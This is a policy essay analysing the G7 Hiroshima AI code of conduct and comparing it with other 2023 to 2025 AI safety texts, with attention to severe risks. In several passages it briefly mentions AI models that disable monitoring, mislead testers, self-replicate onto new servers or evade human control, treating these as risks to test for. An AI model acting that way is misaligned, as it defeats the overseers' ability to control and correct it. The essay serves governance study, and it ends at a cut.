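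The entry on health and safety is much broader than the equivalent 2017 clause, which covered harm through moving parts such as a robot's arm. Because it mentions tool use, the entry also covers software that operates other software, such as an AI agent that changes the settings at a water utility.

The Hiroshima code mentions self-replication in a single line, with no explanation of why copying is dangerous. Developers were already testing for it. Information Age, an Australian computing news site, reported that tests of GPT-4 earlier in 2023 had included whether the model could, in a sense, propagate itself by setting up a language model on a new server. The mention of models that train other models is vaguer, because developers routinely use one model to produce training data for the next, and the drafters did not say which cases should worry developers.

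Neither phrase covers loss of control as a whole. A model could disable its monitoring or mislead its testers without copying itself, and a developer that tested only for copying would miss this. The code also has no provision on shutting down or overriding a system. In the draft it wrote alone in 2017, Japan's ministry told developers to consider both supervision and shutdown, and used the words "loss of control". The code, which Japan negotiated with six other governments and the EU, is narrower on this subject. However, Action 1 applies to accidental as well as intentional risks, which gives some support to a developer that wants to test whether a model disables monitoring or misleads testers.

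The drafters defined only the last entry, on chain reactions, by the size of the harm. Their upper limit is "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". "Domain activity" presumably means a whole sector, such as banking. A pandemic or the failure of several countries' power grids would affect more than a city, although the entries on CBRN weapons and critical infrastructure would cover the causes.

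The governments asked developers to look for certain capabilities but gave no opinion on how likely these were to cause a catastrophe. The code contains neither the word "extinction" nor any estimate of probability. Information Age therefore went too far at the time in calling the passages on self-replication and weapons "a tacit endorsement" of the controversial view that AI may threaten humanity's existence, as nuclear war does. The site also called the entries on bias, threats to democracy and offensive cyber capabilities "fairly standard fare", although the G7's digital ministers had not mentioned offensive cyber capabilities in September.

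### After the tests

Several other actions matter for severe risk, although they rarely mention it by name. Under Action 2, developers should monitor released systems for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and take "appropriate action". The G7 governments encourage them to pay outsiders who find weaknesses, for example through bounty schemes. If many users started asking a model about enhancing a virus, the developer should notice and respond under this provision. The response could include withdrawing the model, but the code does not mention withdrawal. It also does not address models whose weights anyone can download, which a developer cannot recall.

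Under Action 3, developers should publish reports on "all new significant releases". The reports should include details of safety and security evaluations, and the results of red-teaming to evaluate the system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". That phrase implies a decision point before release and that some systems will be unfit, but the code has no standard for fitness and leaves the judgment to the developer.

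Action 4 covers sharing information with other developers, governments and researchers, including evaluation reports, attempts to get around safeguards, and "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities". An unexpected ability to deceive testers would fit the last description, so a developer could report signs of losing control under Action 4 even though the list in Action 1 does not mention them. The drafters set no deadline and named no agency to receive the information. Developers are to share it with public authorities "as appropriate", and the reporting should protect intellectual property.

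Under Action 5, developers should adopt, publish and regularly update their own risk management policies, and train their staff to follow them. A company could use its policy to set capability levels and state what it will do when a model reaches one of them. A policy without such levels would also satisfy the action if it explained how the company identifies and handles risks.

The most concrete provisions are in Action 6, on security. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or customer checks, and can train away its refusals. Under Action 6, developers should keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment with limited access", protect them physically, review their security regularly and run a programme to detect insider threats. That programme should match the protection the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. This standard is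 practical because companies already know how to guard trade secrets. But it ties security to commercial value, and a model with modest commercial value could still be very valuable to a hostile state.

Under Action 8, developers should prioritize research that reduces societal, safety and security risks. The examples include democratic values, children's safety, intellectual property, privacy, bias and disinformation, with climate impacts added at the end. They do not include research on biological misuse, cyberattacks or keeping control of a system. A company could fund only research on bias and cite the text in support. The general term "key risks" is broad enough to cover loss of control, but the text does not specifically encourage companies to research it.

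The remaining four actions cover watermarks, AI for global challenges, technical standards, and data. Only the action on standards has some bearing on severe risks, because it encourages developers to help write common methods for testing and cybersecurity.

### The six questions put to the code

| Question | Answer | Basis in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons? | Yes | First entry in Action 1's list |
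| Offensive cyber capability? | Yes | Second entry, with the remark on defensive uses |
| Loss of control or self-replication? | Self-replication only | Fourth entry; nothing on oversight or shutdown |
| Stopping point? | No | "Not acceptable" and "fitness" appear without a measure |
| Outside checking? | Yes, in general terms | "Independent external testing measures" in Action 1 |
| Consequence? | No | Voluntary guidance, with a promise of monitoring tools |

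The answer on outside checking is the most debatable. Under Action 1, testing "includes" independent external measures, with no "where possible" qualifier. No earlier Japanese or G7 text had as strong a provision. But the developer selects the tester, decides how much access to give and can ignore the findings. A company could hire a friendly consultant for a week and report that it had complied. For readers who think outside checking requires an examiner the developer did not choose, the answer would change to "no".

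The Hiroshima code says that some ways of developing AI are unacceptable, and it expects developers to judge whether a system is fit before it leaves development. However, it does not set a stopping point, because it names no result that would make a system unfit. It could have named one and still been voluntary.

In the code's preamble, the governments promised to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. In December the G7 ministers also planned a website listing the organisations that commit to the code. They did not say that an organisation could be removed from the list.

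### GPT-6 Astra under the code

A recent model shows how these provisions would work together. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, the American developer OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. The level is part of OpenAI's own risk policy. The Hiroshima code has no levels, so the label triggers nothing in it. For a model with such capabilities, the G7 provisions would apply in roughly this order:

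1. The developer decides whether the code covers the model. There is no threshold, but a leading company could hardly deny that its new flagship is among the "most advanced AI systems".
2. It tests the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, in a secure environment and at several stages. It also brings in independent testers. It chooses the tests, the testers and the time they get.
3. It adopts measures against the risks it has found. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, check customers' identities or reserve the strongest capabilities for people who defend computer systems. The code does not favour any of these.
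4. It secures the weights, to a standard that it considers appropriate to the danger.
5. It decides whether the remaining risk is "unreasonable" or "substantial", using its own definitions, and whether the model is fit to leave development.
6. If it releases the model, it publishes a report with details of its evaluations and the results of red-teaming. It also shares what it has learned about dangerous capabilities with other developers and public authorities, as far as it considers appropriate.
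7. After release, it watches for misuse and responds.

In such a case, releasing the full capability to anyone with an account, with no safeguards, would be very hard to reconcile with the code's commitment to adopt mitigation measures or with the statement on substantial risks. Critics could quote both passages against the developer. But the developer could defend almost any choice between that and withholding the model entirely. It could cite the remark on defensive uses if it gave the full capability to a few hundred security firms, or the preamble if it gave the capability to nobody.

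The code also does nothing to make companies' judgements comparable. Another developer might build an equally capable model but have no "Critical" level in its policy, or set that level too high for the model to reach. The same provisions would apply to both companies, and neither would have to explain why their labels differed.

If a company used such a model only internally, the provisions on testing and on the security of weights would still apply, because they cover development. Action 3, the code's main reporting provision, would not apply, because it ties the transparency report to a release. The public might then learn nothing about the model from that provision.

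## Three views of what Japan's diplomacy achieved

The Hiroshima code lists weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models as risks, but leaves nearly every decision about them to developers. A reader can conclude that Japan's diplomacy helped address severe risks, weakened the response to them, or made little difference.

Judgments of the code depend largely on what it is compared with. It looks like progress to someone who compares it with having no common G7 text. Someone who hoped for a stopping point and an outside examiner will see it as a way of avoiding both. Compared with what American companies had already promised the White House in July 2023, it looks like a copy.

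Few writers on the code ask what it did about severe risk specifically. Its defenders write mostly about compatible laws, human rights and trust, and its critics mostly about accountability. Applying their arguments to biological weapons or loss of control often requires an inference they did not make.

### The case that it helped

The fullest defence comes from Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University's law school and David Socol de la Osa of Hitotsubashi University. Their 2025 paper, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compared the code with AI policy in Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found a good deal of overlap. CSIS published an earlier version, *Shaping Global AI Governance*, in May 2024. Habuka once worked at Japan's financial regulator, according to his CSIS profile, *Hiroki Habuka*.

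Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the code can bridge the differences between G7 members' approaches to regulating AI. The EU had a comprehensive, binding AI Act and Canada was working on its own law, while the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom preferred lighter rules for particular sectors. A company active in all of them would face different duties in each. A voluntary text has an advantage here because no government has to change its law to accept it.

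In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) of Keio University in Japan applies similar reasoning to the whole world. She considers binding global rules unlikely because countries differ in their legal traditions, institutions and technology. She calls the alternative "incremental convergence", in which governments agree on principles, learn from each other and gradually bring their rules closer together.

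Including everyone helps address severe risk because of where the developers are. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that most companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries, and the leading ones are American. A strict text without the United States would have missed the companies whose models were most likely to reach dangerous capabilities first. A weaker text that included them might therefore do more good, though neither would cover Chinese developers.

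The next premise is that the code describes severe risks in language that every G7 leader endorsed, so an official who wants money for testing can cite it. Oddly, the code's defenders hardly use this argument. In their summary of Action 1, Habuka and Socol de la Osa mention red-teaming and the need for trustworthy, safe and secure systems, but not weapons or self-replication. The premise is still sound, because the code itself mentions both.

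Supporters also value voluntary texts because governments can revise them quickly, and the G7 promised to revise the code when necessary. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suspect that the drafters defined advanced AI loosely so that the definition could keep up with the technology. Yoshinaga adds that legislation lags behind AI development and that detailed rules could stifle innovation.

Soft law can be revised quickly, as Japan's domestic guidelines show. Japanese ministries published their AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and updated them that November and again in March 2025, whereas few parliaments would amend a statute twice within a year. The Hiroshima code is harder to revise, because any change needs the agreement of seven governments and the EU, while the ministries can rewrite their own guidance when they like.

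The last premise, and the one Habuka and Socol de la Osa develop most, is that the code gives differing national laws a common reference. They describe several ways in which a text that nobody enforces can still acquire force:

- A company follows it early because it expects regulation on the same lines.
- Two companies write it into a contract.
- A court considers it when deciding whether a developer is liable for some harm.
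- A legislature cites it or copies its content.

If a hospital's contract with an AI supplier required the tests in Action 1 and the supplier skipped them, the hospital could sue for breach of contract, even though no government enforces the code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought the legislative route was especially promising in the EU, because its AI Act provides for codes of practice and lets international standards influence them.

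CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, makes the bolder claim that such influence had already occurred. Officials from the United States, Japan and the EU told Allen and Adamson that the G7's work had helped with their own rules, and members of the European Parliament said the code had directly inspired parts of the AI Act. The paper does not name the officials, and the Japanese government paid for it. President Biden issued his executive order on AI on the day the G7 published the code, so any influence on the order must have come through the negotiations rather than the published code.

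In these accounts, Japan matters as a go-between. Habuka argues in CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* that the United States wants to export its own values with its AI, while Japan wants interoperability, meaning rules that work together across countries with different values. He regards the Hiroshima code and the reporting on it as a success for this approach, and thinks Japan could become a "trusted nexus" in a divided field. CSIS's earlier *Norms in New Technological Domains* argues that Japan, as the only Asian member of the G7, is well placed to ease worries that global standards have a Western bias.

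The Japanese government itself makes grander claims. It subtitled a February 2024 article about the Hiroshima AI Process "Leading the Global Challenge to Shape Inclusive Governance for Generative AI". In December 2024 Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, promised that Japan's legal system for AI would be "a model for the world". In both cases the government claimed leadership in AI governance as a whole, but did not claim that Japan had made a catastrophe less likely.

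The academics make a more modest case, defending Japan's work as a foundation that they expect someone to build on. Habuka and Socol de la Osa write that the code's "lack of specificity" limits its practical use, and they want the G7 to consider certifying high-risk systems, auditing them repeatedly and classifying them by potential harm. Allen and Adamson call the eleven principles "too vague" for developers to implement as they stand. Yoshinaga concedes that the Japanese model relies on trust, and that the government may have to regulate more strictly if that trust fails. She also suggests reviving the principle of controllability, which Japan proposed in 2016 and the G20 left out in 2019.

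### The case that it diluted

Critics can begin from the same vagueness, which makes the code cheap to endorse and lets a government present its endorsement as action.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes a sharp version of this argument. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, AI executives proposed an international standards body led by the United States. The commentary warned that standards limited to technical issues would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something", and that voluntary compliance would make the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". It was about the companies' proposal, not the Hiroshima code, and focused mainly on competition and innovation, but its reasoning applies quite well to the code's provisions on severe risk.

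Brookings also gives an example of the G7 doing more. In 1989 the group set up the Financial Action Task Force to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which hurts it in financial markets. The G7 had no court or inspectorate then either. The example weakens the excuse that the G7 can't attach consequences to a text, although blacklisting a country is different from blacklisting one of the world's most valuable companies when it is based in a member state.

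Three researchers in Canada, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), came closer to criticising the Hiroshima process itself. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* points out that nobody evaluates the answers to the OECD's questionnaire. An organisation that fills it in completely can use the Hiroshima brand even if its facts are wrong or its risk management is poor. The process's website says the brand is not an endorsement, but the researchers think companies want it anyway. They conclude that the reporting framework collects useful information without making anyone accountable for "the most important AI risks".

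The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* presents the framework more favourably, saying that companies can now offer comparable information about their risk management "for the first time". Both descriptions can be true, since comparable answers may still be unverified. Da Mota and colleagues do not oppose the process. They wrote that no other transparency initiative had the same structure and the same support from states and companies, above all from the United States and its leading developers. They wanted governments to require reporting, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. They also wanted a council of outside experts and interested groups to assess the reports.

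Another criticism is that the code spreads attention over many lesser harms. Action 1 lists bias and disinformation alongside CBRN weapons. Habuka and Socol de la Osa inadvertently illustrate the problem when they recommend that the code include a comprehensive list of typical AI risks. Their examples are false outputs, deepfakes, copyright infringement, job losses, environmental damage, bias and privacy. They also call for attention to systemic risks, but none of their examples involves weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. If two careful academics who admire the code can write such a list, a busy official might also overlook the weapons risks at the top of Action 1.

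Shamir and Khullar (2025), analysts at the research institute RAND Europe, are among the few critics to name specific severe risks. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, written after the Kananaskis summit of June 2025, they argued that the G7 should have dealt with CBRN misuse, the theft of model weights and loss of control. The leaders' statement on AI had focused on growth and adoption. Shamir and Khullar blamed this focus on a worldwide turn toward innovation and competition, and they wanted the G7 to build on the Hiroshima code. Their article supports the claim that attention moved away from severe risk, but it gives no reason to think the code caused that shift.

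The G7 may also have paid too little attention to catastrophic risks beforehand for much to be lost. CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI* noted that the G7's earlier statements of 2023 focused more on harmful content than on risks inherent in the technology. A text that mentioned weapons and self-replication, even briefly, therefore increased attention to such risks, at least at first.

The most serious criticism is that voluntary texts reduce demand for binding ones. A minister asked about AI-designed pathogens can point to the code, and a company that opposes a new law can point to the report it has already published. Legislators busy with other problems may accept either answer.

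Critics who want binding rules call the code insufficient but do not claim that it did harm. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of CAIDP told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". They asked for enforceable policies, including a duty to terminate AI systems that evade human control. The code lacks this kind of stopping point. In the same statement they called the Hiroshima process "critical progress", and CAIDP belongs to the Partners' Community, a circle of companies and institutions attached to the Friends Group.

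Laura Petrone, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, made a similar argument in 2023. She told the news site Verdict that "Identifying the AI risks alone is not enough", and agreed with Věra Jourová of the European Commission that the code should serve as a bridge until regulation was in place. Petrone also thought it critical for the G7 to include its members' differing approaches. On her account, dilution would begin only if governments stopped at the code and did not go on to regulate.

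The claim that the code reduced pressure for law is an inference that none of these critics makes, but some evidence about Japanese motives makes it plausible. In February 2024 a project team of Japan's ruling party outlined a bill with notification and reporting duties for advanced AI. According to CSIS, the bill was meant less to reduce risks in Japan than to spare the country criticism for inadequate legislation if AI caused trouble elsewhere. A government with that aim might find a well-regarded international code as useful as a statute. CSIS also judges that Japan's AI strategy gives interoperability priority over reducing risks at home, and that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about AI threatening human survival. There is almost no discussion in Japan of setting strict rules in advance for all sectors, which may be why the published criticism seems to come mostly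 from abroad.

The best argument for this side may come from Habuka's account of Japanese law in his 2025 paper for CSIS. EU authorities can act when a company fails to follow a required process, such as risk management, while in Japan the decision to enforce depends on whether harm has occurred. Japan's approach is workable for a faulty hiring tool, because the victims can complain and the company can fix it. It makes much less sense for an engineered pandemic, where enforcement after the harm would come too late to matter. Habuka does not draw this conclusion, but soft law backed by liability may be the wrong tool for catastrophic harms, even if it suits ordinary ones quite well.

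### The case that it made little difference

Nobody seems to have defended this view in full. The record is consistent with it, and most of the evidence for it comes from people who were making some other point.

Part of this view is that the content came from elsewhere. When the White House announced the American companies' commitments in July 2023, it said it wanted them to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process, according to the text reposted by News Photos Features. It had already consulted Japan and 19 other countries about them. American officials therefore had the G7 in mind for this material months before the code appeared. They were courteous about Japan's leadership, but the list of risks went from Washington to the G7.

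The consultancy Forrester took a similar view of the rest of the text. Its blog post on the October 2023 announcement, *The G7 AI Guidelines*, describes the new documents as an incremental addition to the OECD's principles. That description is fair for the provisions on transparency and accountability, but it fits those on severe risk less well, because the OECD's 2019 principles mentioned neither weapons nor self-replication.

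The United States and the companies also limited what Japan could achieve. CSIS writes that Japan knows it can neither set standards through market power, as the United States can, nor drive global standardisation, as the EU does. It has therefore tried to get core principles agreed internationally without intervening in US and EU decisions about their own rules. A chair with that strategy is unlikely to press for a clause that the United States or the EU dislikes.

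American resistance was visible later, in May 2026, when French officials said that the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players" in the G7's talks on technology (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*). The officials were still negotiating with the US government, which was under a different administration from the one that had agreed to the Hiroshima code. Their account shows the sort of limit that a G7 presidency can face, but not whether Japan faced it in 2023.

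Any effect of the code is hard to detect because it came out in the same week as Biden's executive order and the British AI Safety Summit. A developer that began testing its models for biological risks in 2024 could have been responding to any of the three, to its own earlier promises or to its insurers.

There are two good replies to this view. First, an unoriginal text can still have effects. The American commitments bound, at least morally, only the companies that made them, whereas the code addresses every organisation that develops advanced AI, including Japanese and European ones. Dozens of governments outside the G7 have since declared support for the process. Spreading the content of the commitments more widely was an achievement, though a smaller one than writing them. Second, the effects of soft law are difficult to observe, so a lack of evidence for them is easily mistaken for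 evidence that there were none.

This view also conflicts with the other two. If the code changed little, Japan deserves little credit for it, and the code can't have displaced much safety work or prevented many laws.

### Where the three views disagree on the facts

Four factual questions are more useful than a general debate about the merits of soft law, because the answers should differ depending on which view is right.

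| Question | If it helped | If it diluted | If it made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a stronger text possible in 2023? | No. A firmer text would have lost the United States or some other member | Yes. The G7 could have agreed at least a voluntary stopping point or firmer outside checks | No. Any presidency would have ended up with much the same text |
| Did companies change their conduct? | Yes. Some began tests, safeguards or disclosures because of the code | Only on paper. They published more and released models as before | No. They described what they were already doing |
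| Did promotion displace safety? | No. Work on severe risk continued alongside work on adoption | Yes. The broad list made it easy to drop the gravest risks | Perhaps, but because of competition and American policy |
| Did voluntary rules lead to firmer ones? | Yes. Later laws took over the code's content or referred to it | No. Governments and companies used the code as a reason to wait | Some firmer rules followed, for reasons of their own |

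Whether a stronger text was possible matters most to the charge of dilution. If no G7 member would have accepted a stopping point, Japan gave nothing away by leaving it out. The best evidence would be a negotiating draft that showed who proposed what and who objected. Without one, the next best evidence is what the same governments and companies accepted elsewhere at about the same time. If a stronger text was possible, that would also undercut those who think the code helped, since they justify its weakness as necessary to include everyone.

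The number of published reports is weak evidence that Japan's diplomacy changed company conduct, because a company can report practices it adopted years earlier. Stronger evidence would be a test or safeguard that a company introduced after October 2023 and had no other reason to introduce. Smaller or Japanese developers are more likely to provide such evidence than the American companies that had already made promises to the White House. But those American companies build most of the models that could cause a catastrophe, so changing how other companies behave might do little to reduce severe risk.

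A claim of displacement requires evidence of a cause as well as a change. The G7's texts could cover severe risk less each year simply because every government had become more interested in AI's economic benefits. Blaming Japan's diplomacy would require evidence that Japan chose to promote AI when it could have chosen safety, or that officials treated the code as proof that severe risk needed no further discussion. Evidence that Japan kept raising severe risks while other members lost interest would weaken the claim.

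Firmer rules that followed the code were not necessarily influenced by it. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the code, so the Hiroshima Process cannot have prompted the Act, although it may have influenced parts of the final text. Wording that a later law shares with the code is better evidence of influence, unless both took it from the White House commitments. The claim that governments used the code as a reason to wait needs separate evidence, such as a minister citing it when rejecting a bill. The content of firmer rules also matters for severe risk, because a law that borrowed only the provisions on watermarks would count as a success for interoperability but would do nothing to stop the release of a dangerous model.

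## Whether a stronger text was possible in 2023

No negotiating draft of the Hiroshima code is public, so the evidence on whether a stronger code was possible comes from official statements, press reports from the summer and autumn of 2023, and other texts that the same governments and companies accepted.

### What the governments wanted

The idea of a code seems to have reached the G7 from the European Commission. On 31 May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's digital chief, attended a US-EU trade and technology meeting in Luleå, Sweden. Hendrix (2023), in *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, interviewed Mark Scott, a Politico journalist who had been there. According to Scott, the Commission had written a two-page note on a voluntary code, and Vestager gave it to the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, over lunch. The two sides hoped to present a joint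 version to the G7 in the autumn. Scott thought they would struggle to agree on anything "beyond platitudes".

Vestager wanted a code that companies would sign, as a stopgap until laws were ready. She said it could include external audits and watermarking, according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) describes her goal as non-binding international standards on risk audits, transparency and other requirements.

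IET's *Voluntary AI ethics code could come within weeks, EU chief says* reported that the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, spoke at the same meeting of voluntary codes open to all like-minded countries. But by 12 July, the day G7 members' views on a joint framework were due in Tokyo, the White House had decided that everything was going too slowly and was making "its own push", according to Brussels sources cited in Table.Media's *International rules for AI* (2023). On 21 July the White House announced the American companies' commitments.

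The Biden administration appeared open to regulating AI. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House document containing those commitments, called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that AI would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. In the same document, the administration promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Its obstacle was Congress, which Scott did not expect to pass any AI law before 2024. But a voluntary G7 code needed no vote in Congress, so that obstacle does not explain why the code lacks a stopping point.

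Britain was putting its effort into separate arrangements. TIME reported that in June 2023 several developers agreed to give Britain's new Frontier AI Taskforce priority access to their models for safety testing. The government was also preparing its own summit at Bletchley Park. The official statements do not show what British negotiators asked for in the G7 talks.

Japan's preferences are better documented, though partly through an anonymous source. An official close to the deliberations told The Japan Times (2023) in July that Japan was leaning towards rules softer than the EU's and closer to the American approach. The government hoped AI would raise economic growth and help make the country a leader in advanced chips. The newspaper said Japan's position could weaken the EU's efforts to make its own rules a global benchmark. Japan's communications ministry, summarising that spring's G7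 texts in December 2023, wrote that members had stressed interoperability between different national frameworks. That aim suits a chair that does not want to choose between the American and EU approaches.

In public, Japan mostly collected other members' views. Official statements do not show that it proposed a capability threshold or reintroduced the supervision and shutdown provisions from its own 2017 draft, or that it opposed either.

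### How the talks ended

On 9 October the ministers met informally in Kyoto and agreed on draft principles for public comment, according to a timeline from Japan's communications ministry. Four days later the European Commission opened a survey on the draft to help define the EU's position, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines* reported. The finished code came out 17 days after the survey opened, which left little time to rework it in response.

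Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was in the United States to coordinate on AI when the G7 reached agreement, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023). His trip is weak evidence that American consent was the last thing outstanding.

The EU got some of what it wanted. Vestager wanted external audits, and the code included "independent external testing measures", but developers would choose the tester. On the day of publication, the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) said the first signatories would follow "in the near future", and the Commission's president urged developers to sign. However, the code mentions only organisations that "may endorse" it. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) described governments asking their companies to commit.

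The G7 left monitoring to the OECD and the following year's Italian presidency, according to *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework*, by Italy's Department for Digital Transformation. The handover was probably easy to arrange. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024), a set of slides, lists Iida, a Japanese official, as chair of both the G7's Hiroshima working group and the OECD's committee on digital policy.

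### The White House list, phrase by phrase

Techworm's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, others to manage AI risks* lists all six other G7 countries among the 20 governments that Washington consulted about the American commitments. The table compares the risks that the companies promised to examine with those in Action 1 of the Hiroshima code.

| White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Change |
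|---|---|---|
| Companies will give the risks "significant attention" | Organisations will "devote attention" to them "as appropriate" | Softened |
| "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as lower barriers to weapons | Nearly the same wording, plus nuclear risks and non-state actors | Widened |
| "Cyber capabilities" that can "aid" finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with a remark on defensive uses | "Offensive cyber capabilities" that can "enable" the same, with the remark copied | Almost unchanged |
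| System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | The same, plus interference with critical infrastructure | Widened |
| Models that copy themselves or "self-replicate" | The same, plus models that train other models | Widened |
| Societal risks, "such as bias and discrimination" | The same, plus violations of law and a separate entry on democracy and human rights | Widened |
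| No equivalent | Chain reactions that affect up to a city, a sector or a community | Added |

Five of the code's seven entries therefore come from the American list, in the same order and often in the same words. The softening also began in Washington, where the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) required companies to consider the risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That qualifier is better than the G7's "as appropriate", which could refer to cost or convenience, because a company relying on the American wording has to point to something about its model.

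Some other parts of the commitments became stronger and others weaker. The American promises applied only to new models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so every existing model was exempt. The G7 dropped that limit and asked for tests throughout a system's life. The companies had promised to publish results bearing on a model's "fitness for deployment", but under the G7 code the results concern an earlier judgement, whether the model is fit to leave development.

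The rule that companies should guard against insider threats as strictly as they do for their most valuable trade secrets came from the United States. The G7 added physical security and regular reviews, but it left out the requirement to limit access to people "whose job function requires it" and kept only "limited access". It also weakened public reporting. The companies had agreed to publish evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities, as far as they could responsibly disclose them. The G7 code lists dangerous capabilities only under information to be shared with other developers, governments and researchers, not in the public report.

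The G7 also inherited gaps from the White House text, which does not say when developers should stop and does not mention shutting a system down. Its only item close to loss of control is self-replication. Its commitment on research priorities covers bias, discrimination and privacy, which helps explain why the code's research action does not mention biological misuse or human control.

This supports the view that Japan's diplomacy made little difference, at least to the list of risks, because American officials and companies had written most of it before the G7 ministers drafted their principles. Still, the list might have been left out of the code. The ministers omitted it from their September statement, about seven weeks after the White House had published it, and someone then added it to the code by the end of October. The United States is the obvious candidate, but the official statements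 do not identify the government responsible. They also do not identify who added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure and chain reactions, which improved the list's coverage of catastrophic risk.

### What other convenors obtained

Four other texts show what governments and companies were willing to accept in roughly the same period.

Britain's summit opened two days after the G7 published its code. GZERO Media (2023) reported that China's vice-minister of science and technology attended, along with the heads of several AI companies. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU warned that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or problems controlling the systems. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories, including all the G7 members, asked developers to test their models and be open about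 their plans for dangerous capabilities, but set no limits.

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless it could reduce them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would meet these commitments. Shamir and Khullar count the commitments among the milestones of the period when safety was at the top of the international agenda.

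The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and requires companies to assess four risks in particular: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capability, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may not go ahead if a model exceeds that level. It must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which carries fines.

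The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Negotiations were already under way in 2023, when 上河辺 surveyed them alongside the Hiroshima process. Japan signed it in February 2025, though a country is bound only once it ratifies. The treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies mainly to public authorities, lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, and exempts national security activities.

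| Text | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyber capability | Loss of control or self-replication | Stopping point | Outside checking | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes, except nuclear | Yes | Self-replication only | No | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Self-replication only | No | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology only | Cybersecurity in general | Loss of control | No | No | No |
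| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No, only "severe risks" | No, only "severe risks" | No | Yes, set by each company | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | No | No | No | No, but states must consider bans on some uses | Oversight of states' compliance, not tests of models | Legal duties for states that ratify |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, set by each company | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, through the AI Act |

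The Hiroshima code does better than some of the other texts on the first two questions. It is more informative than the Seoul commitments about which dangers to test for, but it is weak on what happens after the test.

The convention is the least useful comparison, although it is the only treaty. It shows that Japan's government will sign a binding text on AI in some circumstances. But it does not mention weapons or loss of control, so it is poor evidence that the G7 could have agreed strict rules on either.

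The EU code is much more relevant in content but was drafted under very different conditions. Almost a thousand stakeholders and four working groups led by independent experts took part, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Members of the European Parliament still complained about a draft and wanted the Commission to reject any version that failed to protect society from systemic risks.

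The EU also had leverage that Japan lacked. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, complained in July 2025 that American companies had to sign the code to reach the European market. A former EU policymaker strongly rejected his claim that last-minute tactics produced the signatures. If Kratsios was even partly right about market access, the companies signed because of a law and a large market, neither of which Japan could offer in 2023.

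The EU code may also draw partly on the Hiroshima code, which members of the European Parliament described to CSIS in 2024 as the best available starting point. The EU code's stronger provisions therefore do not by themselves show that the Hiroshima code could have been stronger in 2023.

### Could the code have named loss of control?

A stronger text was almost certainly possible in 2023. At Bletchley, two days after the G7 code came out, every G7 government accepted wording about problems of control. If any member had strongly objected to mentioning the idea in the code, it had dropped that objection by then. China accepted the wording too, so the idea can't have been very controversial among diplomats.

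One explanation for the omission of loss of control is that the drafters started from the American list, which mentioned self-replication but not loss of control, and nobody added it. A more complicated one is that the governments divided the work, with the G7 writing practical guidance for companies while Britain's summit handled the more speculative dangers. The ministry's timeline mentions the British summit as a possible venue for promoting the G7's work outside the group, so Japanese officials at least had both events in mind. But the G7 included self-replication, which is no less speculative than a system that resists shutdown.

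### Could it have included a stopping point?

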